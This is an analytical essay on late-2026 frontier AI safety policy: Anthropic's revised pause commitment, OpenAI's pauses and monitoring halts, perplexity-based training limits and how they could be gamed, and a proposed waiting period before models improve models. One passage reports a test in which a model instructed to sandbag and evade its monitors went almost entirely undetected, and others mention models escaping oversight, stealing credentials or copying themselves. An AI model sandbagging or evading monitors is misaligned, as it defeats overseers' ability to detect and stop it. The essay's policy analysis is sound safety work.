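### How firm the commitments were

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, weakened that commitment. According to the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

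Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case that others should act too. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It put its more ambitious goals in a public roadmap, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

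I think the reasons are sincere, and they apply especially to AI research thresholds, which are the most ambiguous. But the new condition may rarely hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy would almost never require a pause unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

OpenAI's framework has a different exception, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

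This makes some sense for misuse, because blocking help in one's own model prevents little harm if terrorists can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. The argument doesn't apply to self-improvement. If a rival is recklessly automating its research, a second company that does the same adds to the risk, because its system might escape oversight too. Google partly recognises this difference. It lists what rivals' public models can do among the factors it considers when judging safeguards against misuse, but not when judging safeguards for AI research. In both cases, however, it allows itself to match its security to the protection that others give similar models.

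The companies paused some work in 2026, though no AI research threshold required it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited form fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining work case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until late August. In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company said this pause came at a competitive cost.

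A company may stop without a threshold requiring it to if something has visibly gone wrong. This is a good sign of companies' willingness to act, but it is less encouraging for early thresholds, which are meant to make companies act before anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI's new monitoring includes a smaller kind of halt. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule suits an ability that isn't tied to a specific harm quite well, because it responds to what a model does, it stops one run rather than a whole programme, and a false alarm delays work by only hours.

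The closest thing to a test of an AI research threshold is what Anthropic did after announcing in November that it had met its own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, in January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) He said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. The delay looks like the sort of response the threshold should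 lead to, but it isn't evidence that the threshold caused it.

It isn't yet clear what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would require if a model reached the Critical level for self-improvement, under the revision OpenAI promised in August. The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest complete version, and on 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

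### Limits based on perplexity

The proposals of November 2026 are even less tied to any particular harm. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the essay the same day, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

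To calculate perplexity, take a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower values mean better predictions.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token would rise only from about 47 to 50 per cent. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then.

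He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define "well enough" in advance as a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble).

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles, which People Matters summarises in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first is that the industry should limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and adjust the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should show it has sufficient safeguards before going past each successive capability threshold. Under the proposal, the first threshold should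 focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can follow what a model is doing. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

Monitorability is a good safeguard to require when a threshold doesn't name a specific harm, because people have to notice what a model is doing before they can stop it, whether it is trying to steal credentials, sabotage an experiment or copy itself. Monitorability helps less if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

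The requirement could also be very demanding. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and evade its monitors, the monitors missed almost every case. OpenAI might therefore already fail a requirement to catch most such attempts. In a reply to Davidmanheim's forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after reaching a limit, even if it is. If he is right, developers would have to either stop indefinitely or resume on weak evidence.

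#### Can perplexity do the job?

One advantage of a perplexity limit is that, unlike Anthropic's threshold, it doesn't require a judgement about how much of a speed-up comes from automation, because perplexity falls whether people or AI systems found the improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz includes a reaction from a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity. The researcher thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because automated research seems to greatly improve how efficiently a company uses its computers.

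The most immediate objection is that log-perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 5,000-byte passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln pᵢ is 1,000 for each. The first divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.80. The second divides it into 1,500 and gets 0.67. Only the second would cross a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that this would disadvantage Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

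Three OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to correct and that nobody had yet made a specific proposal. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested such a measure. Microsoft had already published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test text and the same tokens. Other developers don't have that text, and according to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures.

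Gains made after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning, are harder to deal with because perplexity misses them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI could have developed all of its early reasoning models without triggering a limit set just below GPT-4's value.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the size of this gap by comparing the scores of reasoning models with published weights on Epoch AI's index of general capability. At a fixed perplexity, the scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A company with 12 months of lead time would then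 have about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34, which would still be very useful. However, Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put much more money into the other methods.

Gaming is another problem. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily make its model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be easy, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both think a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay deployment, because a limit on models leaves companies free to keep accumulating better methods.

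Successive limits would also be difficult to space. One of Pachocki's own caveats, listed in Mint's *Explained*, is that text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Near this floor, small improvements in perplexity correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor were at 0.60, a step of 0.05 from 0.76 would remove 31 per cent of the avoidable error, but the same step from 0.66 would remove 83 per cent. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

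O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that predicting text well doesn't track real-world risk. He would test what models do in isolated environments, including whether they respect limits on their access. His objection is strong if perplexity has to indicate a particular danger, but Pachocki makes a causal claim, that better prediction is the main way surprising new abilities appear. Mowshowitz accepts that the jump in mathematics happened but questions how much of it came from lower perplexity, since everything else was improving at the same time.

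A perplexity limit seems best as one trigger among several. If perplexity falls quickly, developers have a reason to test again and to check whether their monitors still work. The limit would be a poor basis for a halt on its own, because it can miss large gains and nobody can say what a model can do at a given perplexity.

### A waiting period before models improve models

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei also proposes that regulators block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. His most distinctive proposal would limit how soon a company may use a new model for AI research.

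Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes the rule, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a voluntary 14-day wait to new models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

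This fits a bootstrapping step better than the other responses do. It slows the loop itself, gives people time to study each model, and lets customers use it in the meantime. It also has more effect as the loop speeds up. The table shows how fast progress would be if a company did no work towards the next generation while it waited.

| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
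|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 months | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a small burden at today's pace of AI development. It gives staff some time to examine a new model, but it would hardly restrain rapid self-improvement, because a company could still complete up to 26 model generations a year. A 90-day wait would limit it to about four, however fast its models worked.

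The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. A company could also release many small improvements, each too minor to count as "significantly more capable". A rule would have to count these improvements together, for example by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait. The exemption for safety work needs a definition, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

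Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has other objections to the plan, Freedom Bunker reports. He says that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses controlling the officials who could block it, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep out new competitors. The first objection applies to any mandatory threshold, and more strongly when the regulator has a lot of discretion. A fixed waiting period gives the regulator less discretion than a rule that requires it to judge whether safeguards are adequate, though the power to extend the wait restores some of that discretion.

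Competition limits what voluntary requirements can achieve. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic told investors in a filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei says that voluntary action won't be enough and that the requirements must eventually bind every frontier developer.
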